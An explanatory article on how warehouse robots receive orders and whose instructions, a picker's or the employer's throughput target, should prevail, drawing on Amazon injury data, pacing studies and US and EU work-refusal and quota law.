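# Whose orders a robot should follow on a shared work floor when workers and employer disagree

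## How a robot on a shared floor gets its orders

Warehouses and factories use robots to carry stock, pick items and sort parts, often within reach of people doing related work. The robots take their tasks from the employer's software, but the people beside them also give instructions, such as to stop, wait, slow down or bring a particular item first. When the two conflict, the design of the machine and its software determines which one the robot follows, even if nobody considered the question beforehand. An order of authority is a written rule, set in advance, that states whose instruction prevails on which matters.

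In this invented case, a picker works at station 6 of a warehouse that ships household goods. A mobile robot brings her totes (open plastic boxes of stock) and takes each one away after she has made ten picks from it. Management has set the station a target of 300 units an hour, which gives her twelve seconds a unit and a fresh tote every two minutes. Four hours into the shift, she tells the robot to slow down. She could sustain 240 units an hour, or a tote every two and a half minutes. The robot has a microphone and a language model, and can parse what she said. But a lorry leaves at six with whatever the station has packed, and the fleet manager, the software that assigns tasks and routes to all the robots on the site, still has the target set at 300. The robot keeps bringing totes on the two-minute schedule.

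The 300 is a throughput target, the number of units per hour or shift that management sets for a station, line or site. It becomes a quota once the employer applies it to the picker herself, with consequences if she misses it. If the robot drops to 240 at her request but her quota stays at 300, her work is easier that afternoon but her performance record suffers.

### From the target to the wheels

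An order changes form several times between the manager's office and the robot's wheels. Products differ, but managers usually start by setting a target for each station, based on delivery promises and the number of people on shift. Warehouse management software, which records stock and customer orders, splits those orders into single picks and releases them to stations at a rate that matches the target. Fleet management software turns each release into a transport job with a robot, a route and a priority, and holds robots back where two would block an aisle. The robot's own planner receives a job such as "tote 4471 to station 6, priority 2" and computes a path and speed to avoid any obstacles its sensors detect. Motor controllers convert the result into wheel speeds many times a second. A separate safety circuit can cut the drive at any moment, overriding the planner.

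At Amazon, a model named DeepFleet does part of the fleet-level work. PC Gamer's *Amazon will soon deploy more bots than it employs people* quotes the company as saying that DeepFleet will coordinate robot movement across its warehouses and improve travel time by 10%. A large building may have several kinds of machine to coordinate. Amazon runs eight different robotics systems together at its site in Shreveport, Louisiana.

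The order no longer includes the figure of 300 units per hour when it reaches the robot at station 6. It gives the robot a tote, a destination and a priority, but no hourly rate to weigh against the picker's request. If the robot drove more slowly, the fleet manager would register late deliveries and might well send a second robot to make up the difference. So the robot could do what the picker literally asked without changing the pace of her work.

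| Stage | What it settles | How a worker on the floor can act on it today |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Units per hour for the station | Through a supervisor, a safety representative or a union |
| Warehouse management software | Which picks go to which station, and when | By reporting a shortage, damage or a fault on the station screen or headset |
| Fleet manager | Which robot carries which tote, by which route | Usually through a supervisor or control-room operator; some stations have a pause control |
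| On-board planner | Path, speed, distance from obstacles | By stepping into the robot's path; by speech, on the few robots that accept it |
| Motor control and safety circuit | Driving and braking | By pressing an emergency stop |

The picker's direct controls act on the robot's motion, but her pace is set by the first three rows, which she can mostly change only by going through somebody else. The emergency stop is poorly suited to anything short of an emergency, since it halts the robot (on some sites the whole zone) until someone resets it. A picker who used it to catch her breath would hold up her colleagues and probably have to explain herself. Station screens let her confirm a pick or report a missing item. Voice headsets typically recognise a short list of fixed phrases, such as "ready" or "repeat", that doesn't normally include a request for fewer totes.

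That leaves the supervisor, who can change a target or send help, and who may also take advice from software. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes an Amazon system that uses live and historical data from a building to recommend actions to operations managers. They can ask it, for instance, where to move people to avoid a bottleneck. Amazon planned a pilot at a Tennessee site for the 2025 holiday season. A supervisor who listens to the picker may therefore also have a recommendation on the screen that conflicts with what the picker wants.

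Algorithmic management is the general term for software that assigns, paces, monitors or evaluates work, in place of or alongside a human manager. Project Eluna is an example that works alongside a human manager. The warehouse software and fleet manager at station 6 also qualify, even if the employer bought them as logistics tools, because the arrival of totes sets the picker's pace. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports an expert's claim that such robots could "dictate the pace of work", as they already do in the invented warehouse. Findings of more minor injuries at robotic sites have added to this worry.

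### The machines

Mobile robots do most of the carrying. Amazon got its first large fleet by buying the company Kiva in 2012. A Kiva-style robot drives under a shelving unit, lifts it and brings it to a person who picks items from it. The later Hercules model stands about 20 centimetres high and lifts around 567 kilograms, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. In many warehouses these robots run in a fenced area, and pickers meet them only through the openings at their stations. Other robots share aisles with people, so workers have far more chances to give them instructions directly.

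Fixed arms stay in one place and have traditionally worked behind fences, because they are fast and strong enough to kill. Collaborative arms limit their force and speed so that a person can work at the same bench. Amazon's arms include Robin, which lifts parcels out of piles, and Vulcan, which has a sense of touch and reaches into crowded shelf compartments. Amazon wanted Vulcan partly so that people would not need a ladder to reach compartments about 2.4 metres up. 虎嗅网 reports that Vulcan attempted 5,157 extractions between January and March 2025 and completed 4,690, or 90.9%. Roughly 19.4% of requests went to people because the system could not plan the pick, and the shelf then had to make an extra trip. Work therefore also passes from the machine to people, who have to do every pick Vulcan cannot complete and do not choose when those picks arrive.

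Humanoids have two arms and a roughly human build, and their makers hope to fit them into spaces designed for people without rebuilding the production line. But Amazon's chief roboticist, Tye Brady, dismissed the form as "doing technology for technology's sake" in an AFP interview that SpaceDaily carried in November 2025, and argued for starting from the function instead.

### What changes when a robot takes spoken requests

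Engineers decide what a robot's buttons do before it arrives, but spoken orders are open-ended, so robots use two kinds of model to act on them. A vision-language-action model turns visual information and instructions into motor commands (Google DeepMind, 2025). Newer systems add a reasoning model above it. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind divides the work between the two. The reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, takes the user's instructions, observes the room, breaks the task into steps, sends them to the vision-language-action model and tracks progress until the task is done. In one demonstration, someone asked an Apollo 2 humanoid, made by the American company Apptronik, to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot fetched the can from a table, carried it to the shelves and put it in place.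 Tasks can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Google DeepMind also tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain, and the model can bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close.

With such a model on board, the tote robot becomes a second place where orders enter the system. The picker could previously take her request only to a supervisor, but now the robot can turn it into a plan. Its designers then face questions that didn't arise with a button. Is the speaker the picker, her supervisor or a passing lorry driver? Does that person have any say over this robot? Does "slow down" apply to one tote or to the rest of the shift? Parada's term "user instructions" suits a demonstration with one user better than a floor where a picker, a supervisor and a fleet manager all instruct the same machine. Developers of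 language models rank sources of instructions for chat assistants, but that helps the picker only if somebody has decided where she belongs in the ranking.

### What runs every day and what is still on trial

Amazon's robots routinely carry goods. The company put its millionth robot to work in June 2025, in Japan, and had robots at more than 300 sites, Silicon Canals reports. In October 2026 Scott Dresser, a vice president at Amazon Robotics, told *Ars Technica* that the fleet exceeded a million and that most of it moves and transports goods. Arms that grasp items or parcels directly numbered only in the thousands, though 虎嗅网, which relayed the interview, adds that Amazon expected to more than double them during 2026. The company employs over 1.5 million people full-time and part-time, according to its 2025 annual report, as cited in 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). Amazon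 has said that robots play a role in 75% of customer orders, a figure that counts help at any stage and does not measure the robots' share of the work. Amazon calls itself the world's largest operator of mobile robots, so a contract warehouse with thirty of them may look quite different.

Robotic picking is less established. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) found Vulcan active in only a couple of facilities, where it handled the top and bottom shelves of four-shelf units and people did the rest. Wider use is due in 2027. Announcements in this field can also become outdated quickly. Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system of coordinated arms, in October 2025 and was testing it in South Carolina. It was no longer in use by February 2026, according to an update to Greenawalt's article.

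The most prominent trial of humanoid robots dates from 10 November 2026, when *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model. Apollo 2 robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, placed loose metal brackets in designated containers with a success rate of 96%. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as still a proof of concept. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that the company did not disclose how long the task ran, how many attempts it counted or how fast the line moved. The 96% is hard to use without those details. At the pace of station 6 it would mean twelve failures an hour for someone to clear up, but nobody outside the project can tell whether the robots worked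 at anything like that pace. Neither news article mentions line workers giving the robots instructions.

WardsAuto reported that Mercedes-Benz had earlier tested Apollo in Berlin on carrying components and assisting workers on the line. BMW is piloting humanoids from the technology company Hexagon at its Leipzig plant, though King (2026) cautions in *BMW Wants To Replace Factory Workers With Human-Shaped Robots* that they are less autonomous than people would presume. In January, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced joint research with Google DeepMind to put Gemini models into its Atlas humanoids, beginning with the car industry. This was a plan at that point, not a deployment.

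In late 2026, robots like the one that brings totes to station 6 are common, but it is unusual for one to take free-form spoken requests. That could change without humanoid robots. Google DeepMind opened its reasoning model to outside developers in July 2026, and a vendor could in principle connect such a model to a wheeled robot that already works on the floor.

### Whose robot it is, and who talks to it

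A principal is a person or organisation on whose instructions or interests an AI system should act. On a work floor, the employer is usually the principal that deploys the robot. It buys or leases the machine, signs the contract with the vendor, sets the target, controls access to the fleet manager and answers to customers when orders run late. The picker, who does none of this, is an affected person because the robot's motion and pace affect her body and her working day, even if she never speaks to it. She also gives the robot instructions, some of which it needs to function, such as the signal that she has finished with a tote.

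Chat assistants are a partial parallel, because a customer who types to a company's chatbot is also instructing a system that somebody else deployed. But the customer can close the window, while the picker cannot get away from the robot without leaving her post. This difference weakens any inference from chatbot users to the picker.

"The employer" may be several firms. A temporary-work agency may employ the picker, a logistics contractor may run the building, and the retailer whose goods she picks may set the target. The deploying principal is then whichever firm configures the fleet manager, and that firm may not be her employer.

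A worker can still be a principal on some matters even though the employer is the deploying principal. In the World Economic Forum's *Should robotic design follow these three laws?*, a robot designer argues that workers should be in control of the robots around them, and feel that they are, and that designers should avoid anything that makes people feel rushed. The argument appeals to the employer's interest because it rests on performance and staff retention as well as respect. It doesn't cover station 6, where the rush comes from the employer's own target.

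Workers make four kinds of requests to robots. A stop request is a demand, by button, gesture or speech, that the robot stop moving immediately. A safety objection is a worker's statement, before or during a task or motion, that it is dangerous, such as "that stack will tip if you take the corner so fast." A pace request is for the robot to deliver work more slowly or to pause, as when the picker wants 240 units an hour. A task request is for something other than the assigned task, such as a roll of tape from the stores.

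The robot can carry out a stop by itself. A pace request requires changes to the fleet manager and to the rate at which the warehouse software releases picks. A task request takes the robot away from a job that somebody is waiting for, so the fleet manager has to find another robot or delay the job. A safety objection may require a person to inspect the stack. Workers don't say which kind of request they are making, and the same words can express different kinds. "Slow down" is a pace request if the picker's shoulders ache and a safety objection if the robot has just clipped her bench.

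## Measuring what throughput targets cost workers

The picker at station 6 could sustain 240 units an hour, and management has set 300. Deciding which rate the robot should follow requires knowing how 300 already affects the people who work at it. If it does them little harm, her request is mainly about comfort, and loading the six o'clock lorry on time may reasonably matter more. If pickers at that rate tend to have bad shoulders within a year, the target does harm that the fleet manager's calculations leave out. Most of the evidence comes from Amazon, partly because its fleet is large and partly because US law requires warehouses with 20 or more employees to file annual injury records, which outsiders can read.

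### Robotic and conventional warehouses at Amazon

The most useful comparison is a study by Gordon Burtch of Boston University, Brad Greenwood of George Mason University and Kiron Ravindran of IE University, published in *ILR Review* in April 2025, according to 凤凰网. They compared Amazon's robotic and traditional fulfilment centres, where staff pick and pack customer orders. Their 2023 working paper covered more than 140 US warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. The main result was that robotic centres had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025).

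"Severe" injuries here are those that make a worker miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries are sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often lead to reassignment or light duty but not to days at home. A picker who can no longer raise her arm and spends two months checking labels at a desk is counted as having a non-severe injury.

Whether total injuries rise or fall depends on how many of each kind a warehouse starts with. If a conventional site has 100 severe and 100 non-severe injuries a year, the study's percentages would change those to 60 and 177, raising the total from 200 to 237. A site that starts with 150 severe and 50 non-severe injuries would end with 90 and about 89, so its total would fall. The total rises wherever the conventional site has more than about one non-severe injury for every two severe ones. The same study can therefore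 support opposite headlines about whether robots reduce injuries.

The timing of injuries is better evidence of the effect of throughput than the totals are. Non-severe injuries at robotic sites rose most in busy periods such as the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale. The robots were presumably much the same in July as in June, but the volume of orders changed. This suggests that pace is a cause, though peak weeks also bring overtime and new recruits.

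Burtch and his colleagues also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites described the work as "not physically exhausting" and better than at the older buildings. They also reported much higher performance targets, in some cases two to three times the pick rate expected at sites without robots. They said the work was so repetitive that some burned out and others "zoned out". People who post about their jobs are not a random sample of the workforce, but their accounts suggest where the extra strains might come from.

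The comparison has limits that matter for station 6. Amazon decided which buildings got robots, and those buildings may differ from the others in age, size, stock or management. The data stop in 2020, before touch-sensitive arms such as Vulcan arrived. Most importantly, the researchers compared types of building and did not vary the target while holding the robots constant, so the 77% reflects both the robots and the rates managers set. An employer who kept the robots and lowered the rate might keep most of the 40% gain and avoid much of the 77% loss. The study cannot show this, but it gives a good reason to try it.

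### Why the parties' injury figures differ

The Strategic Organizing Center, an alliance of US unions that campaigns to organise Amazon's workers, has published several analyses of the injury records Amazon files with the federal safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). By the center's count, Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, over 54% more than its other sites, as the labour-law blog OnLabor reports. Journalists at Reveal examined internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found injury rates 50% higher where there were robots. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020), which reports their findings, cautions that the figures are correlational. Amazon, however, says its sites with robots had 8.5% fewer injuries in 2023 than its sites without them, according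 to Fortune (2024).

Much of the conflict between 40% fewer severe injuries and 54% more serious ones in the same buildings comes from how light-duty cases are classified. The Center counts an injury as serious if it forces a worker to miss work or do a lighter job, whereas Burtch and his colleagues put light-duty cases among the non-severe. Definitions probably don't explain the whole difference. In 2020 Amazon recorded roughly five light-duty cases for every four lost-time cases. With that mix, a 40% fall in lost-time cases and a 77% rise in light-duty cases would raise the combined number by about 25%, less than half of the 54% increase. The two figures also cover different years, and the Center's is a plain comparison of two averages.

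Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) breaks the company-wide record down by type of case. These are injuries per 100 full-time workers at Amazon's US warehouse and logistics sites, rounded:

| Type of case | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost time | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Light duty | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Other recordable cases | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
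| All | 6.6 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

Lost-time injuries more than halved in four years while light-duty injuries rose by about a third. The *ILR Review* study found the same pattern, which has at least two possible explanations. Robots may have taken over the lifting that causes fractures, leaving people with repetitive work that damages tendons. Or managers may have got better at finding light work for people who would once have stayed at home, in which case the same injuries were recorded in a different category. The second explanation could also account for part of the study's 40%, if robotic sites offer light duty more readily.

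Light duty is a significant outcome. Amazon's sites recorded about 1.69 million days of it in 2024, or 46 days per case even when averaged across all 36,694 serious cases.

Whether Amazon's warehouses appear more dangerous than its competitors' also depends on which category of injury is counted. The Strategic Organizing Center put the 2024 serious injury rate at 5.9 per 100 workers in Amazon's warehouses, nearly twice the 3.0 in all other warehouses. Light-duty cases account for the whole gap. Amazon's rate for lost-time injuries alone was lower, at 1.0 against about 1.5 elsewhere.

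Amazon objected to the "serious" label as early as 2020, and said that the recovery time it grants inflates the numbers. That is plausible, since an employer that lets injured workers ease back in will record more restricted days than one that doesn't. After an 18-month investigation, the Senate HELP Committee, which covers health and labour, alleged that the numbers were too low. According to the Center's summary of the committee's December 2024 report, Amazon failed to refer workers to outside doctors, which kept some injuries off the record, and tracked an internal injury rate starkly different from the one it published. The regulator, OSHA, is in a poor position to settle the dispute. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2023) concluded that OSHA collected minimal injury data and did not effectively enforce employers' duty to report.

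The choices of benchmark and starting year also widen the gap. Amazon compared itself with US warehouses of more than 1,000 employees, which average 5.4 injuries per 100 workers, while the average for all warehouses is 4.8. Large sites may well be a fairer match for Amazon's, but Amazon employs 79% of the people in that size class, so it was largely comparing itself with itself. *Amazon Says Its Injury Rates Are Down* (Fanger, 2024) reports that Irene Tung of the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, had already challenged the previous year's safety report. Amazon promised in 2021 to halve its injury rate by 2025. By 2024, the rate had fallen by about a tenth since 2020, or by nearly a quarter since 2021.

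In response to critics, Amazon says it has spent more than $2 billion on safety since 2019, including on adjustable-height workstations and software that keeps picks between shoulder and mid-thigh height, and that robots now do more of the heavy and repetitive work. But the spending doesn't show whether the work has become safer, and the light-duty figures in the table have barely changed since 2021.

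Surveys give much larger numbers. The University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 frontline Amazon warehouse workers in 2023, and 41% reported an injury on the job, according to Retail Brew (2023). This is compatible with an official rate of 6 or 7 per 100, which covers one year and only injuries that required time off the normal job or treatment beyond first aid. A worker answering a survey can think back over several years and include a strain that nobody wrote down. The Center ran an online survey in February 2021 and received nearly 1,000 replies. Respondents agreed that robots had sped up the work and forced them into fast, repetitive motions, according to 凤凰网. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a union survey, so the replies are better evidence of what kind of harm to look for than of how common it is.

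### Evidence about pace itself

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the target, though the weekly counts come closer. Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of Prime Day 2024, up from 770 the week before, and 1,043 in the week of Cyber Monday. More people work longer hours in those weeks, so part of the increase would happen even if each hour of work were as safe as usual. But internal Amazon documents seen by the Senate committee showed that injury rates were also highest in peak weeks. The documents also showed understaffing, with only 71% of the needed posts filled for Prime Day 2021.

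In 2020, Amazon relaxed its production pressure to make room for COVID precautions, and injury rates dropped markedly. According to the Strategic Organizing Center's summary of the Senate committee's findings, the company commissioned internal studies to find out why, the study team recommended easing the pressure, and leaders rejected most of the recommendations because they did not want to slow production. The following year, injuries rose from 6.6 to 7.9 per 100 workers, which fits that account. The comparison is weak because COVID rules also changed how many people stood in one place and how they moved around. The account also comes from a Senate investigation as summarized by a union alliance, and neither source is friendly to Amazon. It is still the most direct evidence available that the pace of work affects injuries separately from the machines.

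### Whether the picker or the robot sets the pace

Pace can harm workers in ways that injury logs don't record. In *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) surveyed more than 1,500 hourly workers at 16 fulfilment centres of a single US retailer who did the same job with either collaborative robots, conveyors or hand-pulled carts. Compared with cart workers, those with robots reported lower job satisfaction, less authority over decisions, less use of their skills and less support from supervisors and colleagues. They also felt less secure and more alienated, and were more inclined to leave. Their answers resembled those of conveyor workers.

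The conveyor comparison is the relevant one for station 6. Someone pulling a cart controls its speed, but a conveyor sets the pace for whoever stands beside it, and Kowalski describes both common types of warehouse robot as choosing the route, setting the pace and doing the hauling. All the sites belonged to one company, so differences in pay and policy between employers can't explain the result. However, the retailer didn't assign workers to technologies at random, and the survey doesn't separate the effect of pace from that of everything else a robot changes.

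Robots don't have to set the pace of work. Pasparakis, de Vries and de Koster examined who is in control when a person and a robot pick orders together in their 2021 working paper, *In Control or under Control?*. *Logistics Research* published the paper in 2026, so its research predates most of the robots now on sale. In a talk, *Cobotic Order Picking Systems*, René de Koster described experiments in which the robot either leads the picker or follows, and concluded that such robots can raise picking performance substantially "with proper deployment". An employer can't assume from this that the robot must lead. In 2023 the same three researchers studied the effects on workers in *Assessing the impact of human–robot collaborative order picking systems on warehouse workers*, noting that warehouses were finding it increasingly hard to recruit and keep staff.

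Newer work treats the arrangement as the warehouse's choice. *Picking the best bot* (Ghorashi Khalilabadi, Roy and de Koster, 2025) compares policies for teaming pickers with mobile robots and states that throughput depends critically on which policy a site adopts. The paper examines output, not strain. But if the policy matters that much to output, a manager who has tried only one has no basis for saying the others would reduce output too much.

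These studies concern pickers who walk the aisles with a robot, so they apply to station 6 only by analogy. The equivalent of leading there would be pressing a button to call the next tote, instead of receiving one every two minutes whether or not the picker is ready. An employer could test this directly by alternating the two arrangements weekly and recording units, wrong picks, breaks taken and soreness at the end of the shift. Differences in output and errors would show up within weeks, but strain takes longer to appear, so a short trial that found no injuries would prove little.

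### Managers who overrode Amazon's staffing software

A target can also be wrong because the people who set it lack information that people on the floor have. Two Business Insider stories from 2026 give a detailed example, although they are about assigning staff, not controlling robots. In June the outlet reported from internal documents that Amazon was testing a tool named Full Facility Load Balancing, which rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) gives the projected saving as nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon called those numbers inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

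In July Business Insider reported that managers kept overriding the advice, and 凤凰网 relayed the story in detail. Soon after Amazon first tested automatic enforcement, one warehouse manager asked on the company's internal chat for it to be turned off at once and promised to explain later. Minutes later a product manager agreed to suspend it. Managers complained that the software cut staff in response to brief lulls, took people away from urgent work and stopped them from redeploying idle workers. One said that the automatic moves left parcels circulating in the building that staff should have dealt with the first time. Another asked whether the algorithm accounted for the fact that Henry, who was 6 feet 3 and 250 pounds, was far better at catching up on a backlog than Henrietta, who was 67, under five feet tall and under 100 pounds.

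That last question applies to any throughput target. The target of 300 at station 6 is the same for Henry and Henrietta, and the same in the first hour of the shift as in the fourth. Managers can see some of what it leaves out, such as who is new or which aisle has jammed. The picker knows things her manager can't see, such as how her shoulder feels. The managers could reach a product manager who suspended the software within minutes, whereas the picker has a supervisor and a robot that keeps to its schedule.

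The managers wanted enough people to protect the output of their own areas, and none of the complaints in these accounts concerned injuries, so the managers shouldn't be treated as speaking for their staff. Internal documents also described overstaffing, exploited loopholes and manual edits to time records that hid hours. Some overrides reflected knowledge of the floor and others were a way around the rules, so counting overrides doesn't show how many were of each kind.

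Amazon called the story's premise wrong, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). It said it was piloting the tools at a few US sites to inform managers' judgement, not replace it, and that the chat channel reflected the views of only a handful of managers. According to the internal documents, Amazon cannot measure how accurate the algorithm is unless managers follow it. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* similarly reports that constant overriding seemed to keep the system from working properly. The measurement argument has some merit, because if a manager cancels every move, nobody learns whether the moves would have helped.

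But the argument supports a trial, not permanent enforcement. A site could enforce the advice on randomly chosen shifts, let managers override it on the others if they give a reason, and compare output, backlogs and injuries. Amazon's planning documents instead made enforcement the goal for 2026 and listed fewer manual interventions as a measure of success. That number would fall whether the advice improved or managers lost the power to refuse it.

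### What to measure before the robots start

Injury rates at a single warehouse can differ widely from the company average. Amazon's warehouse at Schodack, New York, had 19.8 injuries requiring missed work or a job transfer per 100 workers in 2021, nearly three times the company's overall rate that year, according to the National Employment Law Project's *Fighting for Safe Work*. An employer therefore needs figures from its own site, covering at least one ordinary period and one peak, before it connects robots to a throughput target.

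- Injuries per hour worked, with lost-time and light-duty cases in separate columns. A single total can hide a swap of one for the other, and a rate per parcel can improve simply because each person handles more parcels. Small numbers mislead as well. A shift of 40 full-time workers at Amazon's 2024 average would expect 2.4 injuries a year, but chance alone would give it none in about one year in eleven, and five or more in about one year in ten. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the jobs that robotics is supposed to relieve, warns of this instability and adds that few injury data distinguish workers by gender, migration status or type of employment. It's worth checking whether agency staff are in the count at all.
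- Pace at each station, hour by hour. A daily average of 280 could mean a steady 280, or 330 in the morning and 230 by the end of the shift, and only the second pattern suggests that people are tiring. The fastest pickers may also be the ones who haven't left yet. If those who couldn't keep up quit in their first month, the remaining staff will make the target look easy.
- Missed and shortened breaks, which quota laws in some US states now address. Payroll systems often deduct a break whether or not the worker took it, so the time between picks is better evidence than the timesheet. Even that fails if she spends her break clearing totes that arrived while she was away, because the station then looks idle or busy for the wrong reason.
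- Requests refused, with the reason and the name of whoever refused. The obvious error is to read a low number as contentment. Pickers who expect a refusal stop asking, and their complaint may next appear as a resignation or a strike. A robot that can't process speech logs no requests whatever anyone shouts at it, so before deployment someone has to collect these by hand, by asking workers what they wanted to change during the shift and whether they told anyone.

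## What the law already takes out of the employer's hands

An employer cannot freely decide whose orders a robot follows, even with good data from its own site, because legislators have already settled some of the conflicts between workers and employers. They did so mostly with foremen, conveyors and machine tools in mind. A worker may leave a post that puts her life in imminent danger, even if her supervisor objects. In some US states, an employer may not punish her for missing a quota that left no time to use the toilet. These duties fall on employers and manufacturers, since a robot has no legal duties. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether a robot should have followed a worker's instruction over its owner's, so outside machine-safety law, any conclusion about what the robot should do is an inference.

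### Refusing dangerous work

In the United States, an employer may ordinarily discipline a worker who refuses normal work over an alleged hazard. The rationale in the federal rule, 29 CFR 1977.12, is that the worker can instead complain to the employer or ask OSHA for an inspection. The rule makes an exception for emergencies, and Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, explained its five conditions to OSHA's regional staff. The worker must reasonably fear death or serious injury, refuse in good faith, have no reasonable alternative and lack the time to go through OSHA. Where possible, the worker must also have tried and failed to get the employer to fix the danger.

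An employer challenged the exception before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Whirlpool's plant in Marion, Ohio, had a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor to catch parts that fell from overhead conveyors. In June 1974 a maintenance worker fell through it and died. Twelve days later a foreman told two of the dead worker's colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, to work on an old section of the screen, although the company had by then forbidden anyone to step on it. They refused, lost six hours' pay and received written reprimands. The court unanimously upheld the rule but stressed its limits. Employees cannot order the employer to correct the hazard or to clear other people out of the area. The rule doesn't guarantee their pay, and they risk dismissal if a court later finds that they acted unreasonably or in bad faith.

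Article 8 of *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989) and the national laws that implement it give workers in the European Union somewhat more protection.

| | US rule, 29 CFR 1977.12 | EU Directive 89/391, Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that triggers it | Real danger of death or serious injury, in the eyes of a reasonable person | Serious, imminent and unavoidable danger (to leave); serious and imminent danger (to act against it) |
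| What the worker may do | Decline the task | Leave the post or area, or use the technical means available to avert harm |
| Whose safety counts | Her own | Her own or another person's |
| What she must try first | The employer where possible, and OSHA if there is time | Her immediate superior, before using technical means |
| What she risks | Lost pay, and discipline if a court finds against her | No disadvantage for leaving; none for acting, unless she was careless or negligent |

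Neither right helps the picker at station 6 with her request for 240 units an hour. Strain builds up over months, so she has time to take it to a supervisor, a regulator or a doctor. Refusal rights don't cover most of the sprains and strains that end in light duty, which are the injuries with the strongest evidence of a link to throughput.

Moving machinery doesn't always legally justify refusing work either. Garrahan describes a worker whose employer assigned him to operate a large machine with many blind spots. He asked for a colleague to watch for pedestrians, and the employer refused because the other operators managed without one. He left the site, and OSHA dismissed his complaint because it found he had no reasonable fear of death or serious injury. A picker who walked off because the tote robots take corners too fast might lose for the same reason, unless a robot had nearly hit her.

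OSHA's guidance is not entirely consistent on how urgent the danger must be. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* requires the worker to genuinely believe that an imminent danger exists, but according to a note in a checklist attached to Garrahan's memo, the risk need not be "imminent". OSHA closed 165 complaints in the 2014 fiscal year because it judged the refusal unprotected, and 138 the year after. Garrahan wrote the memo because staff were getting some of these cases wrong, for instance by turning down people for not contacting OSHA when they had no time to. If trained investigators struggle with the five conditions after the event, a robot shouldn't try to apply them on the spot, and people should settle later whether someone was entitled to refuse.

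The US rule gives workers some protection for stepping away from the machine but no authority over it. The rule mainly affects how the robot's records can be used. Suppose the picker stands clear of a leaning stack, the fleet manager logs station 6 as idle, and another program issues a warning for the idle minutes. The employer has then arguably punished a protected refusal. This suggests that a site needs some way to mark those minutes so that no performance system counts them.

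The rule requires the worker to have asked the employer, where possible, to correct the danger. Its drafters had no reason to consider whether a worker meets that condition by telling a robot, with nobody else listening, that a stack is about to tip. The cautious course is to treat a safety objection spoken to a robot as notice to the employer and to pass it to a named person at once. The law also separately protects raising a concern. In another of Garrahan's examples, a labourer's hands became infected because his protective equipment was unsuitable. His later refusal to work was probably unprotected, but his repeated complaints about the equipment were protected. Employers should therefore never use a log of safety objections against the people who made them.

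Article 8(5) of the directive comes closer to a right to command the machine. An employer must ensure that any worker who faces serious and imminent danger, and can't reach her superior, can use the technical means at her disposal. On a floor with mobile robots, those means plausibly include the stop control. If so, an employer whose robots accept a stop command only from a logged-in operator would probably be in breach. Except in exceptional cases, employers must also refrain from asking people to resume work while such a danger remains. An automatic restart after a timeout would therefore be hard to defend, since sending a worker the next tote on schedule is arguably a request to resume.

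American workers who act together have another basis for refusing, because federal labour law protects strikes over safety, as the justices noted in *Whirlpool*. Workers who leave in good faith over abnormally dangerous conditions do not break a no-strike clause in their union contract. These protections cover the pickers who walk out, but they don't require the employer to slow the robots for those who stay.

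### Quotas that leave no time for a break

Quota laws come closest to addressing the picker's complaint. California's Assembly Bill 701, in force since January 2022, applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. Agency staff can count towards those numbers if the employer controls their terms of work. The employer must give each worker a written description of every quota she works under, including the penalty for missing it. *Labor Code section 2102* bars quotas that prevent her from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet (including the walk there) or complying with safety law. An employer may not discipline her for missing a quota it never disclosed.

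According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)*, a quota that doesn't mention breaks is still unlawful if a worker who takes her breaks will miss it. Suppose the employer turns a rate of 300 units an hour into a quota of 2,400 for an eight-hour working day. Two ten-minute rest breaks and ten minutes of toilet trips leave seven and a half hours, so a picker would have to work at 320 units an hour to meet the quota. If she can manage 300 but not 320, the daily quota is probably unlawful for her.

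The law firm Perkins Coie points out that any action a worker takes to comply with safety law counts as productive time. This implies that she shouldn't lose units when safety rules require her to stop a robot.

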